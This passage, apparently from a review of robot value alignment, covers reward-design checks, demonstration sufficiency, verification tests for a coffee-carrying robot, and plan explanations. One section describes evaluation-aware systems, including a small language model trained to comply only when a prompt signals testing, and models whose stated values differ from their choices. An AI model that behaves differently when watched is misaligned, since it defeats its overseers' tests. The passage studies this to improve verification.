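With the earlier values of 0, 10 and −50, p is 5/6, so driving scores higher on average than not driving as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, this threshold is one crash every 55 km. Raising it to one crash every 100,000 km would require a crash to score about −100,000.

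None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one was for a racing game. Even under the most cautious reward, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the estimate for those drivers would be rated acceptable. One objection to a huge crash penalty is that it could teach a beginner car never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a competent policy, or with a small penalty that rises to its true value as the car improves.

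These checks need little more than arithmetic once someone has the right trajectories, but finding those trajectories can be hard. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that nobody can check by hand for every undesired behaviour a driving reward might encourage, and suggests generating critical scenarios automatically.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, try to avoid the flaws from the start. Designers list what they ultimately care about, find measurable outcomes for it, and use a map of causes and effects to remove redundant outcomes. The person then answers "would you rather" questions about invented trajectories, and each answer cuts the remaining region of weights roughly in half. Either answer leaves some weights, so the answers never contradict each other. However, a mistaken answer can exclude the right weights without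 anyone noticing.

### Whether the robot has seen enough demonstrations

A robot that learns from demonstrations can also assess itself. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have it keep asking for demonstrations until it is confident that its policy would satisfy the person. The robot doesn't know the person's reward, but Bayesian IRL gives it a probability for each candidate R. For each one, it calculates its normalised regret:

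$$\text{regret}(\pi, R) = \frac{V^{*}_{R} - V^{\pi}_{R}}{V^{*}_{R} - V^{\text{random}}_{R}}$$

The numerator is what the person would lose by letting the robot follow its policy π instead of the best one, and the denominator is what they would lose if it acted at random. A regret of 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than random. The robot stops asking when

$$P(\text{regret} \le \epsilon \mid D) \ge \alpha$$

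where D is the set of demonstrations, ε is the regret the person will tolerate, and α is now the required confidence, often 95%.

After one demonstration of the detour in situation 1, the coffee robot assigns probabilities of 6% to a laptop penalty of 1, 44% to 3 and 50% to 4. It plans to take the detour, which has zero regret if the penalty is 3 or 4. If the penalty is 1, the detour loses 2 points, twice the 1 point that choosing between the two routes at random would lose on average, so the regret is 2. The robot is therefore only 94% confident that its regret is acceptable, and it asks for another demonstration. If the person takes the detour again, the robot's confidence rises to 99% and it stops asking.

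The robot still can't distinguish 3 from 4, which makes no difference in situation 1 but does in situation 3. If the robot will also work on the table in situation 3, it has to include that situation in the calculation, and it would then keep asking. Regret also averages over starting states, so it is a weaker standard than Brown and colleagues' definition of alignment, which must hold in every state.

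With more features, the robot can't list every reward, so it draws a random sample of candidates and sorts their regrets from lowest to highest. If it draws 100 samples, using the 95th value as the 95% bound could underestimate the regret by chance. The method therefore uses a value high enough to exceed the true bound with at least 95% probability, which for 100 samples is the 99th.

In simulation, Trinh and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones. One stops when new demonstrations no longer change the policy, and the other when the policy matches demonstrations that the robot has set aside. The regret bound was significantly more accurate about when to stop than the first rule, and about as accurate as the second while needing fewer demonstrations. Older theoretical bounds would have required tens of thousands of demonstrations even for a regret of 0.5. Letting the robot choose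 where to get its next demonstration reduced the number of demonstrations by a further 13%.

Eleven people then taught simulated robots through an online interface, without knowing which rule was in use. The tolerated regret was 0.3.

| Task and measure | Regret bound | Unchanged policy | Set-aside demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Grid world, rating out of 5 | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
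| Driving, states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving, rating out of 5 | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The regret bound needed significantly fewer demonstrations in both tasks, but the differences in ratings were not significant. People made mistakes in 14% of their demonstrations in the grid world and 8% in the driving task. In simulation, the robot's judgement of when to stop remained more than 95% accurate until about 30% of demonstrations were suboptimal.

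A person who already has a safe policy may prefer a second version of the rule, which stops when the robot is confident of a given percentage improvement over that policy. The published formula divides by the old policy's value, so it gives the wrong sign when that value is negative. For example, an improvement from −14 to −10 comes out as −29%.

Both versions assume that the robot's reward function uses the same features as the person's. On the earlier table, the person takes a detour to protect a vase. A robot with no feature for vases prefers the direct route under every laptop penalty it considers, so it calculates a regret of zero and concludes that it has enough demonstrations, however often the person demonstrates the detour. Asking the person to rank the two routes would reveal the error, because every candidate reward ranks them in the wrong order.

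## Testing agreement with a small set of questions

In the vase example, asking the person one question reveals an error that the robot would never find by assessing itself. Brown, Schneider, Dragan and Niekum looked for the shortest list of such questions that determines whether a robot agrees with a person. They call this problem value alignment verification and compare the result to a driving test. The person writes the test once and can then give it to any robot, without having to watch each one in every situation.

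A test T is a set of questions with a rule for passing. Brown and colleagues want the smallest one that keeps two kinds of error rare:

$$\min_T |T| \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned}) \le \delta_{\text{pass}}, \quad P(\text{fail} \mid \text{aligned}) \le \delta_{\text{fail}}$$

Here "aligned" means ε-value aligned, so the value of the robot's policy is always within ε of the best possible under the person's own reward. For exact alignment, ε and the false-pass rate are both zero.

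How far to trust a pass depends on both error rates and on how many robots were aligned to begin with. Suppose 20 out of 100 coffee robots are aligned, and both error rates are 10%. Then 18 aligned robots and 8 misaligned ones pass, so almost a third of the robots with a pass are misaligned. A false fail only leads to some retraining, so it makes sense to set a much stricter limit on false passes.

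The questions a tester can ask depend on who can state a reward. In the easiest case, the person can write theirs down and the robot can report its own. A robot that runs on a neural network may only be able to show what it would do. In the hardest case, the person can't write down a reward either, so the tester has to build the questions from the person's choices.

### Turning choices into a test

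Let q be a robot's penalty for each step and p its penalty for each laptop cell. The person has q = 1 and p = 4. In situation 1 they prefer the detour (10 steps) to the direct route (6 steps and 2 laptop cells), and a robot agrees if 10q < 6q + 2p. In situation 2 they prefer the direct route (8 steps and 1 laptop cell) to the detour (18 steps), and a robot agrees if 8q + p < 18q. Rearranged, these are

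$$2p - 4q > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 10q - p > 0$$

Each inequality describes a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A robot passes if its weights lie strictly inside both half-spaces. If the robot will only ever face these two choices, it agrees with the person whenever its laptop penalty is between 2 and 10 times its step penalty.

| Step penalty q | Laptop penalty p | 2p − 4q | 10q − p | Result |
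|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 9 | Fail |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | Pass |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 14 | Pass |
| 1 | 12 | 20 | −2 | Fail |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fail |

The robot with penalties of 2 and 6 passes because only their ratio matters. The inequality is strict because of the robot in the last row. If the test required "at least zero" instead of "more than zero", that robot would pass this test and every other test of the same kind. But it is indifferent between all routes, so it may choose one the person dislikes. A robot with q = 1 and p = 2 may do the same in situation 1, where it is also indifferent.

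When a robot makes many decisions in a row, there is one inequality for each state s, each action a that is best for the person there, and each action b that is worse:

$$w'^{\top}\big(\Phi(s,a) - \Phi(s,b)\big) > 0$$

The robot's weights are w′, and Φ(s,a) is the expected amount of each feature if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the person's best policy. If all the inequalities hold, the robot can't increase its own reward by departing once from the person's policy. By a standard result in dynamic programming, that policy is then optimal for the robot too. Because the inequalities are strict, the robot never takes an action the person considers worse.

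IRL and testing use different sets of rewards, which are easy to confuse. IRL works with the consistent reward set of a policy, which contains every reward for which that policy is optimal. For the person's two choices, this set includes the boundaries, where p is exactly 2q or 10q, and the all-zero reward. A tester needs the region strictly inside all the half-spaces, which Brown and colleagues call the aligned reward polytope (a polytope is a shape with flat sides).

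Most of the inequalities are usually redundant. Situation 3 requires p > 3.5q and situation 4 requires p < 5q. Any robot that satisfies these two also satisfies the inequalities from situations 1 and 2, so a test for all four tables needs only the inequalities from situations 3 and 4. A linear program can find a redundant inequality by checking whether any weights could break it while satisfying all the others.

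### How many questions it takes

Brown and colleagues prove that a tester can verify exact alignment with any of four kinds of question. They assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it acts optimally for its own reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the person's.

| The robot reports | Questions needed | Coffee robot, all four tables |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | 1 | 1 |
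| Its reward in chosen states | At most one per feature | 2 |
| Its values | For each of those rewards, one for the action and one for each possible next state | 4 |
| Its preferences between trajectories | One for each inequality that isn't redundant | 2 |

If the robot reports its weights, the tester only has to check the inequalities. If the robot reports rewards instead, the tester can solve for the weights. For example, rewards of −1 for a clear cell and −5 for a laptop cell give q = 1 and p = 4. The chosen states have to differ enough in their features, since asking about two clear cells would give the same equation twice.

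Values lead back to rewards through

$$R'(s) = Q'(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V'(s')\big]$$

where Q′ is the robot's estimated total reward for an action, as in the definition of critical states, and V′ is the corresponding total from the next state. If the robot reports −10 for moving on from a clear cell and −9 for being in the next one, and there is no discounting, the clear cell has a reward of −1. When an action can lead to several different states, the tester has to ask for the value of each.

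Preference questions don't require the tester to see the robot's weights. The tester shows the robot the two routes in situation 3 and asks which has the higher total, then does the same for situation 4. Testing a robot with two weights never takes more than two such questions, because the acceptable weights form a wedge with two edges. With more features, the region can have many sides, and each side needs its own question. The robot must be able to answer "neither". If it had to pick a route, a robot that had all-zero weights and guessed would pass the two-question test a quarter of the time.

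### Asking only what the robot would do

Many robots can't report any of this, so the tester can only put them in a situation and see what they do. No number of these action queries can prove exact alignment. If the robot takes the detour in situation 1, its laptop penalty is at least 2. But if the penalty is exactly 2, the robot is indifferent and might go past the laptop next time. The all-zero robot can also take the right action every time, either by luck or because its software happens to break ties in the person's favour.

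The robot can also choose the right action for the wrong reason. If the arm first moves left, it may be starting the detour along the edge of the table or a swing over the person's lap. The half-spaces apply to that move followed by the person's policy, but the robot will follow its own policy.

Brown and colleagues therefore compare three heuristics for choosing the states in which to test the robot. The first uses critical states, picked with the person's values instead of the robot's. The second, borrowed from machine teaching, finds demonstrations that would teach the person's reward to an ideal learner and tests what the robot would do in the states along them. The third finds the inequalities that aren't redundant and tests the robot in the states they come from.

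With the four coffee tables and room for two questions, the critical-states heuristic again selects situations 1 and 2, so robots with penalties of 3 and 6 would pass. The other two heuristics both select situations 3 and 4, which these robots fail. These two heuristics differ when the arm decides cell by cell. A demonstration of the 22-step detour can then produce up to 22 questions, while the polytope heuristic produces a question only where the detour and the direct route separate.

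That favors the polytope heuristic, but its questions are about choices between nearly equal options, where a mistake does the person little harm. The robots that critical states missed lose 2 points and 1 point. Critical states are a sensible choice for a tester who has time for only a few questions and mainly wants to rule out serious mistakes. A misaligned robot may still pass with any of the heuristics.

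### When the person can't state a reward either

A person who can't give weights can still compare routes, and each comparison supplies a half-space directly. But people make mistakes, and a wrong answer moves the boundary. If the person mistakenly picks the detour in situation 4, the test will require a laptop penalty above 5. It will then fail a robot with the person's own penalty of 4 and pass one with a penalty of 6.

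Under the noisily rational model with β = 1, the person picks their preferred route 98% of the time in situation 1, over 99% in situation 2, 88% in situation 3 and 73% in situation 4. They answer all four questions correctly only 63% of the time. The questions that constrain the weights most are also the ones people are most likely to get wrong.

Brown and colleagues' procedure for this case filters the person's answers before making a test from them. It drops answers that look like mistakes given all the others, then comparisons whose difference in reward is too small to matter at the chosen tolerance, and finally anything redundant. Suppose the coffee drinker will tolerate a loss of 3 points. The procedure drops situations 3 and 4 because a wrong choice there loses only 2 points or 1. The remaining answers are both right 98% of the time, and they give the test we started with, which requires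 a penalty between 2 and 10. Robots with penalties of 3 and 6 pass, and this time they should, because neither ever loses more than 3 points on these tables.

The experiments used a driving simulation. With simulated people, the tests reached accuracies of up to 100%, and one of them used only six questions. In a pilot with real preferences, accuracy was 72%. That figure is of limited use on its own, because if 72% of the robots had been misaligned, a tester who failed every robot without asking anything would have done equally well. Accuracy also counts false passes and false fails equally, although they matter to different degrees. The pilot is a first attempt, but it is the only one of these results in which the test depends on real people's preferences, so I would not expect the simulated figures to carry over to a robot in someone's home.

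One way to improve on it is to choose better questions. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) criticises earlier methods for trying to reduce all uncertainty about the weights, when many differences between weights have little effect on what the robot will do. Its method picks questions according to a measure of alignment that the designer chooses, which can take into account where the robot will work. If the coffee robot will only see situations 1 and 2, asking the person a question that separates a penalty of 3 from a penalty of 4 would be pointless.

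Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022), in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, replicated the results for people with a known reward. They rewrote the whole pipeline and extended the grid-world experiments to larger sets of actions and to rewards that are non-linear in the features. They report high accuracy and low rates of false passes and false fails. Their experiments were also simulations.

### Tables the tester hasn't seen

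A test is valid only for the environments used to build it, and asking more questions about the same table may not help. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. This happens whenever a second environment has pairs of trajectories that differ in a way no pair in the first one does. On a table without a laptop, for example, routes differ only in length, so the tester could ask about every pair of routes and learn nothing about the laptop penalty. On a table where avoiding a laptop cell always takes exactly two extra steps, the answers show only whether p is above or below 2q.

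The remedy is to vary the tables. Larian and colleagues, including Brown, developed an algorithm that teaches a reward by first choosing environments and then choosing the feedback to give in each. At every step it adds the environment or piece of feedback that contributes the most inequalities not yet covered. They tested it on 50 small grid worlds and 50 worlds with lava, holding out a fifth of each. In the grid worlds, the rewards it taught led to perfect behaviour in the held-out worlds, whether the feedback consisted of demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or emergency stops. The same amount of feedback spread at random over the worlds did substantially worse. With demonstrations, the algorithm used an average of 4.3 grid worlds and 5.5 lava worlds.

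This was teaching rather than testing, and the simulated teacher made no mistakes and knew the true reward. But Larian and colleagues describe Brown and colleagues' tests as the complementary problem, and the same way of picking environments should work for picking test tables. If it does, half a dozen well-chosen tables could replace a much larger collection.

It still wouldn't cover every possible table, but Brown and colleagues prove that two queries are enough to verify ε-value alignment in every environment with the same states and the same reward function for the person. The environments can differ in their actions, what those actions lead to, where the robot starts and how much they discount later rewards.

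However, each query requires the robot's complete policy, with a choice for every state, in an environment the tester invents. In a simplified version for the coffee robot, the person's reward for each moment is 0 at the destination, −1 in a clear cell and −5 in a laptop cell. In the invented environments, a robot in a clear cell can either stay there forever or take a gamble that puts it at the destination forever if it wins and in a laptop cell forever if it loses. The person is indifferent when the chance of winning is 80%, because a 20% chance of −5 averages out to −1, the same as staying.

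The tester sets the chance to 85% in one environment and 75% in the other. A robot that agrees with the person gambles at 85% and stays put at 75%. With a step penalty of 1 and a laptop penalty of p, a robot is indifferent when the chance is p/(1 + p), so only robots with a laptop penalty between 3 and about 5.7 make both choices without a tie. With chances of 81% and 79%, the range shrinks to between 3.8 and 4.3. With a hundred kinds of cell, each could have its own gamble within the same two environments, so the test would still take two queries, but the robot would have to make two hundred choices. The gap between the chances has to be small for long tasks, because small errors in the reward add up over time.

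An engineer with a simulator could run such a test on a robot whose planner accepts arbitrary rules about what each action leads to. The test is impossible on a real table because nobody can give the arm an 85% chance of staying at its destination forever. The theorem is mostly interesting because it implies that a general test is long when the tester can put the robot in only a limited range of situations.

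### Robots that the test gets wrong

The inequalities are sufficient for agreement but not necessary, so a robot can fail the test and still do everything the person wants. Suppose a table has a detour of 10 steps, a direct route of 6 steps with 1 laptop cell, and a longer detour of 11 steps. The person scores these routes −10, −10 and −11, so they are happy with either of the first two. A robot with a laptop penalty of 6 scores them −10, −12 and −11, so it will always take the 10-step detour, which the person is happy with. But the robot fails because the test requires both of the person's favourites to beat the longer detour, and the robot scores the direct route below it.

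Brown and colleagues guarantee that a robot that passes the test agrees with the person, but a robot that fails may agree too. The guarantee runs in the right direction for safety, and a robot that agrees can fail only when two or more options tie as the person's best. When a robot fails, a tester can find out which inequality it broke and check whether the robot would ever act on the difference.

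Asking more than the inequalities require makes false fails more likely. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons narrow down the weights more than unlimited demonstrations, because comparisons also rank routes that nobody would choose. Ranking those routes is useful for teaching, but in a test it would count against the robot from the previous section, which took the right route and only ranked the two worst ones in the wrong order. Comparisons between routes with different starting points are even riskier, because shaping can reverse them.

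The assumption of a rational robot can also fail in the opposite direction. A robot may have exactly the person's weights but a planner that never evaluates the route along the edge of the table. It passes any test of its weights and then carries the coffee past the laptop in situation 1. An action query would reveal this error. Brown and colleagues' heuristics don't need access to the robot's reward, so a tester can also use them on a robot that plans badly, although without any guarantee. It therefore seems wise to follow a test of the weights with a few action queries.

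The assumption that the person and the robot use the same features is harder to defend. Brown and colleagues reply that features can be as complicated as necessary, but this doesn't help if the person cares about a vase and the robot has no feature for it. A weight query is particularly weak here, since all the weights the robot reports may be right. A preference question can still reveal the missing feature, but only if the tester thinks to include a vase.

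### Whether the robot's answers can be relied on

All the counts above assume that the robot's answers are accurate. How reasonable this is depends on where the answers come from. If the robot has an explicit reward function, an engineer can read the weights from its software but still has to check whether the planner uses them. If a language model produces the answers, its stated preferences may not match its behavior.

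*Mind the Gap* (2026) examines this difference in language models by comparing the values they endorse in the abstract with their choices in concrete scenarios. The size of the gap depended heavily on whether the models could give neutral answers. Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions brought the stated values considerably closer to the models' forced choices in the scenarios. When the scenarios allowed them too, many models consistently answered "it depends" or "no preference", and the correlation between stated values and choices fell to around zero or below.

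This complicates a preference test. The tester has to accept "neither" as an answer to catch the all-zero robot, but a robot that runs on such a model might answer "neither" to nearly every question and fail, regardless of what it would do with the coffee. When the robot answers "neither", the tester could then ask for an action, which at least shows whether the robot treats the two routes alike.

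Another safeguard is to have the robot carry out the option it chooses. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured the preferences of twenty leading AI models by having them choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose. The coffee robot's arm would carry a cup, preferably of water, along the route the robot picked. This takes longer than collecting answers on a screen, but a test with two or six questions leaves time for it.

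Even actions are poor evidence if the robot behaves differently when someone is testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls a system evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any signal correlated with being tested, whether or not the system intends this. A coffee robot whose camera was trained on tidy tables may avoid the laptop on the tidy tables used for testing but overlook it among papers on a real desk. Another robot might have learned that careful behaviour is rewarded only when a tester is present. During the test, both robots look the same as an aligned one.

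Santos-Grueiro proves that when a system can respond to signs that it is being evaluated, no finite test of its behaviour can distinguish the aligned hypothesis from the others that would produce the same results. To show that this can happen in practice, he trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, with ordinary supervised learning. The model complied perfectly when the prompt made clear that it was an evaluation, but behaved differently when the context conveyed this less explicitly.

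The theorem doesn't contradict Brown and colleagues' proofs, which assume that the robot always pursues one fixed reward. An evaluation-aware robot breaks that assumption, so the short test is only as reliable as the reasons for believing the assumption holds. Santos-Grueiro concludes that evaluators need information from inside the system as well as its behaviour. This information is easy to get from a robot with a readable reward function, which is one of the better arguments for building robots that way. With other robots, testers can at least mix the questions into ordinary work to make the test harder to recognise.

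### Random checks and physical robots

A tester who doesn't want to assume anything about how the robot works can draw situations at random instead of choosing questions carefully. If a robot would choose wrongly on at least 5% of tables, its chance of getting 59 random tables right is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So 59 correct choices are good evidence that the robot chooses wrongly on fewer than 5% of tables. This holds even if the robot has unknown features, a poor planner or no reward function.

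Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, develop this idea for requirements that a system meets only on average. A requirement consists of a way to score losses between 0 and 1, a distribution of situations and the highest acceptable average loss. For the coffee robot, one requirement could be that it spills on no more than 2% of trips across cluttered tables. The tester draws n requirements at random, tries the robot k times on each, and accepts it only if its average loss is acceptable on every one. It is enough to take

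$$n = \left\lceil \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon} \right\rceil, \qquad k = \left\lceil \frac{\ln 2}{2\gamma^2} \right\rceil$$

The test then has at most a probability δ of accepting a robot that misses more than a fraction ε of all requirements by more than a margin γ. (Here γ is a margin, not a discount factor, and ε is a share of the requirements, not a loss to the person.) With ε and δ at 5% and a margin of 0.1, the test needs 120 requirements with 35 trials each, or 4,200 trials. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite value alignment verification as the query-efficient approach to the problem. Under its assumptions, the coffee-table example needs only two questions.

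Random checks also have weaknesses. The 5% of tables where the robot may still go wrong could include the one where it pours coffee into the keyboard. The result holds only for the distribution the tester sampled from, which somebody has to choose, and only if the robot doesn't change. If engineers use a failed check to adjust the robot, they need a fresh sample for the next test, because the robot may now be right on the tables already tested without being right in general.

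Brown and colleagues, Panigrahi and Patnaik, and Larian and colleagues all worked in simulation. Researchers with physical robots have mostly judged behaviour directly. Karnan (2024), in *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, discusses value alignment verification as background to his work on robots that drive and walk outdoors, but he checked his own robots by comparing their routes with a person's. His measures included the Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest either route gets from the other, and how much of a route followed the operator's preferences about terrain, such as pavement over grass and grass over bushes.

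The Hausdorff distance would be a poor test for the coffee robot. It would be only a few centimetres between a route just inside the laptop cells and one just outside them, but large between two equally good detours on opposite sides of the table. The share of the route that satisfies the operator's preferences better reflects what the person cares about, but someone has to state those preferences first.

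People can also compare robots without stating any objectives. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) describes RoboArena, in which evaluators compare two robot policies without knowing which is which, and the organisers combine their preferences into a ranking. This works for any robot that can attempt the task. But a ranking has no pass mark, so if every coffee robot in the comparison goes past the laptop in situation 1, one of them will still rank first.

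## Correcting misunderstandings while the work is under way

A robot that has passed its tests can still surprise the person working beside it. Someone may have moved an object, such as a laptop, or the person may be mistaken about what the robot can do. If nobody corrects the misunderstanding, the person may stop a robot that is doing the right thing or fail to stop one that is doing the wrong thing. The misunderstanding is easiest to correct when the robot is right and only has to explain its behavior.

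### The smallest correction that makes a plan look right

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat an explanation as a correction to the listener's model of the task. The robot has a plan π* that is the cheapest in its own model, but in the person's model, M, some other plan looks cheaper. The robot searches for the smallest set of corrections E for which

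$$C(\pi^{*}, M+E) = \min_{\pi} C(\pi, M+E)$$

where C(π, M) is the cost of plan π according to model M. Once the person has accepted the corrections, they can't think of a better plan than the robot's.

Here, a model includes the surroundings, what each action requires and does, the goal, and the penalty for each action, so a correction can address the objective. If the coffee robot takes the detour in situation 1 and the person believes its laptop penalty is 1, the robot only needs to say that the penalty is 4. Expectation alignment starts from the same kind of mismatch but uses it to correct the robot's objective instead of the person's belief.

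*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) gives the example of Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. So to move a block, Fetch picks it up, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. Someone who knows none of this expects Fetch to drive without tucking its arm. The table shows how the plan looks to a person who knows some of the three facts, if every action counts equally.

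| What the person knows | Best plan in their model | Does Fetch's plan look best? |
|---|---|---|
| None of the facts | Pick up, drive, put down | No, the tuck looks wasteful |
| Driving needs a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck, drive, put down | Yes |
| Driving needs a low torso | Pick up, lower torso, drive, put down | No, the torso seems too high |
| Tucking lowers the torso | Pick up, drive, put down | No, the tuck looks wasteful |
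| Driving needs a tucked arm and a low torso | Pick up, tuck, lower torso, drive, put down | No, an action seems to be missing |
| Driving needs a tucked arm; tucking lowers the torso | Pick up, tuck, drive, put down | Yes |
| Driving needs a low torso; tucking lowers the torso | Pick up, tuck or lower torso, drive, put down | Yes, tied |
| All three | Pick up, tuck, drive, put down | Yes |

The smallest sufficient explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm. But if the person later reads in the manual that driving also requires a low torso, the plan will look wrong again. An explanation is called monotonic if learning more true facts can't undo it. Here the smallest monotonic explanations contain two facts, for example that driving requires a tucked arm and that tucking the arm lowers the torso. The extra fact is probably worth stating to someone who will work with Fetch for months,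 but not to a visitor.

To find the smallest explanation, the algorithm starts from the person's model, tries corrections to it, smallest first, and replans after each attempt. The number of possible combinations of corrections doubles with every difference between the models, so 20 differences give over a million. The problem is easier if the person names the plan they expected, because Fetch then only has to show that its own plan is at least as good. A robot can also avoid having to explain itself by doing what the person expects, if that isn't too much worse than its own plan. Fetch can't do this safely, but a coffee robot could take a few extra steps.

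An empirical study also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people explain plans in this way. Twenty-two people played a search-and-rescue robot, and each explained 12 routes to a teammate with an outdated map by marking changes on it. Those who could mark as much as they liked usually marked every difference. Those told to use as little information as possible mostly gave the smallest sufficient explanation, although that instruction is close to a request for one. Participants were more convinced that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written comments.

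### An assistive robot that accepts corrections

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out that the original method requires the robot to know the person's model. Few people would write down their model for a robot. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) instead infer what the person believes from their question. Their robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. If the user asks why it can't grasp the greenish cup, the question implies that they think the robot knows about such a cup and can grasp it.

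A language model picks out the object and action in the question and compares them with the robot's records in a fixed order. It checks whether the records include this kind of object, whether the action is currently possible, whether the robot has located the object, and whether the action has an unmet requirement. The robot gives the first mismatch as its explanation. If the object is there and nothing is blocking the action, the robot says that it hasn't learned the action.

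If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the system corrects the robot's record. If an object is missing, a vision-language model checks the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view. If that fails, the system adds the object to the robot's records, and the user steers the gripper towards the object to show where it is.

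The researchers ran 40 recorded situations three times each on a simulated copy of the robot. The simulated robot was right 100% of the time when explaining that it had not located an object, 79% when explaining an unmet requirement, and 78% when suggesting how to recover. Many of the errors came from object names in the robot's records. A kitchen cabinet was listed under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for an IKEA bag. A short dictionary of such names raised accuracy on unmet requirements to 92%. The same vision-language model did considerably worse with only the camera image, so it couldn't guess the explanations from the scene alone.

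These figures average the judgements of one researcher and of the language model that had written the answers, though the two agreed closely. The experimenters operated the physical robot in the pilot, so there is no evidence yet about how well users would do. Letting the user overrule the robot's records also carries a risk, because if the drawer really is open, the robot will now act on a false belief. So far the system corrects beliefs about objects and actions, and handling differences over goals is left for future work.

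### Working out which part of the reward the person has missed

People don't always ask a question before making a mistake. In *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes (2019) present Reward Augmentation and Repair through Explanation (RARE), a framework in which the robot detects a misunderstanding from its partner's actions. They assume that the person plans well but doesn't know about part of the reward.

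The robot divides the true reward into parts and calculates the best policy for each combination of parts the person might know. For each combination i, a hidden Markov model, a standard tool for judging sequences of observations, gives the probability Lᵢ that someone with this knowledge would have acted as the person did. The robot turns these probabilities into scores with

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{L_i}}{\sum_j e^{L_j}}$$

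Since every L is between 0 and 1, this formula produces scores that are closer together than the probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become scores of 69% and 31%. Over a long sequence of actions, every L shrinks towards zero and the scores become almost equal, so anyone using the formula as published would have to keep the sequences short or rescale the probabilities.

To decide what to say, the robot simulates what the person will do with their current knowledge, and then what they would do if they knew one more part of the reward. It scores each result with the true reward and tells the person the part that improves the score most. Suppose a person is carrying the coffee while the robot watches, and the true penalties are 1 for each step, 4 for each laptop cell and 3 for each cell beside a vase.

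| Route | Steps | Laptop cells | Vase cells | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | 2 | 0 | −14 |
| Middle | 8 | 0 | 1 | −11 |
| Detour | 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

A person who knows only about the steps sets off on the direct route. If the robot mentions the laptop, they will switch to the middle route, a gain of 3 points. If it mentions only the vase, they will stay on the direct route and gain nothing. The robot should therefore mention the laptop. After that, mentioning the vase would gain 1 more point. RARE treats speaking as one of the robot's possible actions, so if each interruption subtracts 2 points, the robot will mention the laptop but not the vase.

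Looking one part ahead can fail when the parts matter only in combination. If the middle route had three vase cells, its true total would be −17. Mentioning only the laptop would then send the person to a worse route, and mentioning only the vase would still change nothing, but mentioning both would lead them to the detour. The number of combinations is also a difficulty, since six parts require 64 policies and 20 require over a million.

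### The Sudoku study

Tabrez and colleagues tested RARE with 26 people, who each played a colour version of Sudoku with Sawyer, an industrial robot arm. The person and the robot played at the same time on a six-by-six board. Each filled in the three rows nearest to them, starting with the closest, so their choices met in the middle. No colour could appear twice in the same row or in neighbouring squares, even diagonally, and nobody could move a block once it was on the board.

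Before placing a block, participants put it in a staging area and solved a multiplication problem. This gave the robot time to speak if the move would make the puzzle unsolvable. For ten participants, it only warned that the move would lead to failure. For another ten, it also named the rule they would end up breaking. The remaining six made no such mistakes, so the robot never interrupted them.

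In eight of the ten games where the robot gave warnings without reasons, the participant made the puzzle unsolvable anyway and the game ended early. This happened in only two of the ten games where the robot gave reasons. The researchers had not predicted this difference and report no test for it, but Fisher's exact test on these counts gives p = 0.02. People who had ignored warnings without reasons wrote that they had seen no reason to believe the robot. One wrote that "it did not give details regarding the wrong step". Of the two who failed despite hearing reasons, one was too absorbed in the game to take in what the robot said, and the other had started to think of it as a competitor.

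Participants rated the robot as more helpful when it gave reasons than when it gave bare warnings (p < 0.009) or never spoke (p = 0.013). They also rated it as more intelligent than the silent robot (p = 0.003), but not significantly more so than the robot that gave bare warnings (p = 0.225). Ratings of sociability did not differ significantly. The comparisons with the silent robot are hard to interpret because the participants whose robot never spoke were those who played without mistakes. All participants were between 18 and 30 and had backgrounds in science or engineering.

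The study supports giving reasons more than it supports RARE's account of why people make mistakes. The researchers had taught everyone both rules and checked their understanding with small puzzles. So participants probably knew the whole reward but failed to see several moves ahead, which RARE assumes people can do. The reasons helped anyway, perhaps because people learned from them where to look. One participant said the robot had taught them to think further ahead.

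### When the robot is the one who is wrong

RARE also assumes that the robot has the complete true reward. This was safe in the Sudoku game because the researchers had trained the robot on every solution to the board. It is less safe when a robot has learned its reward from a few demonstrations.

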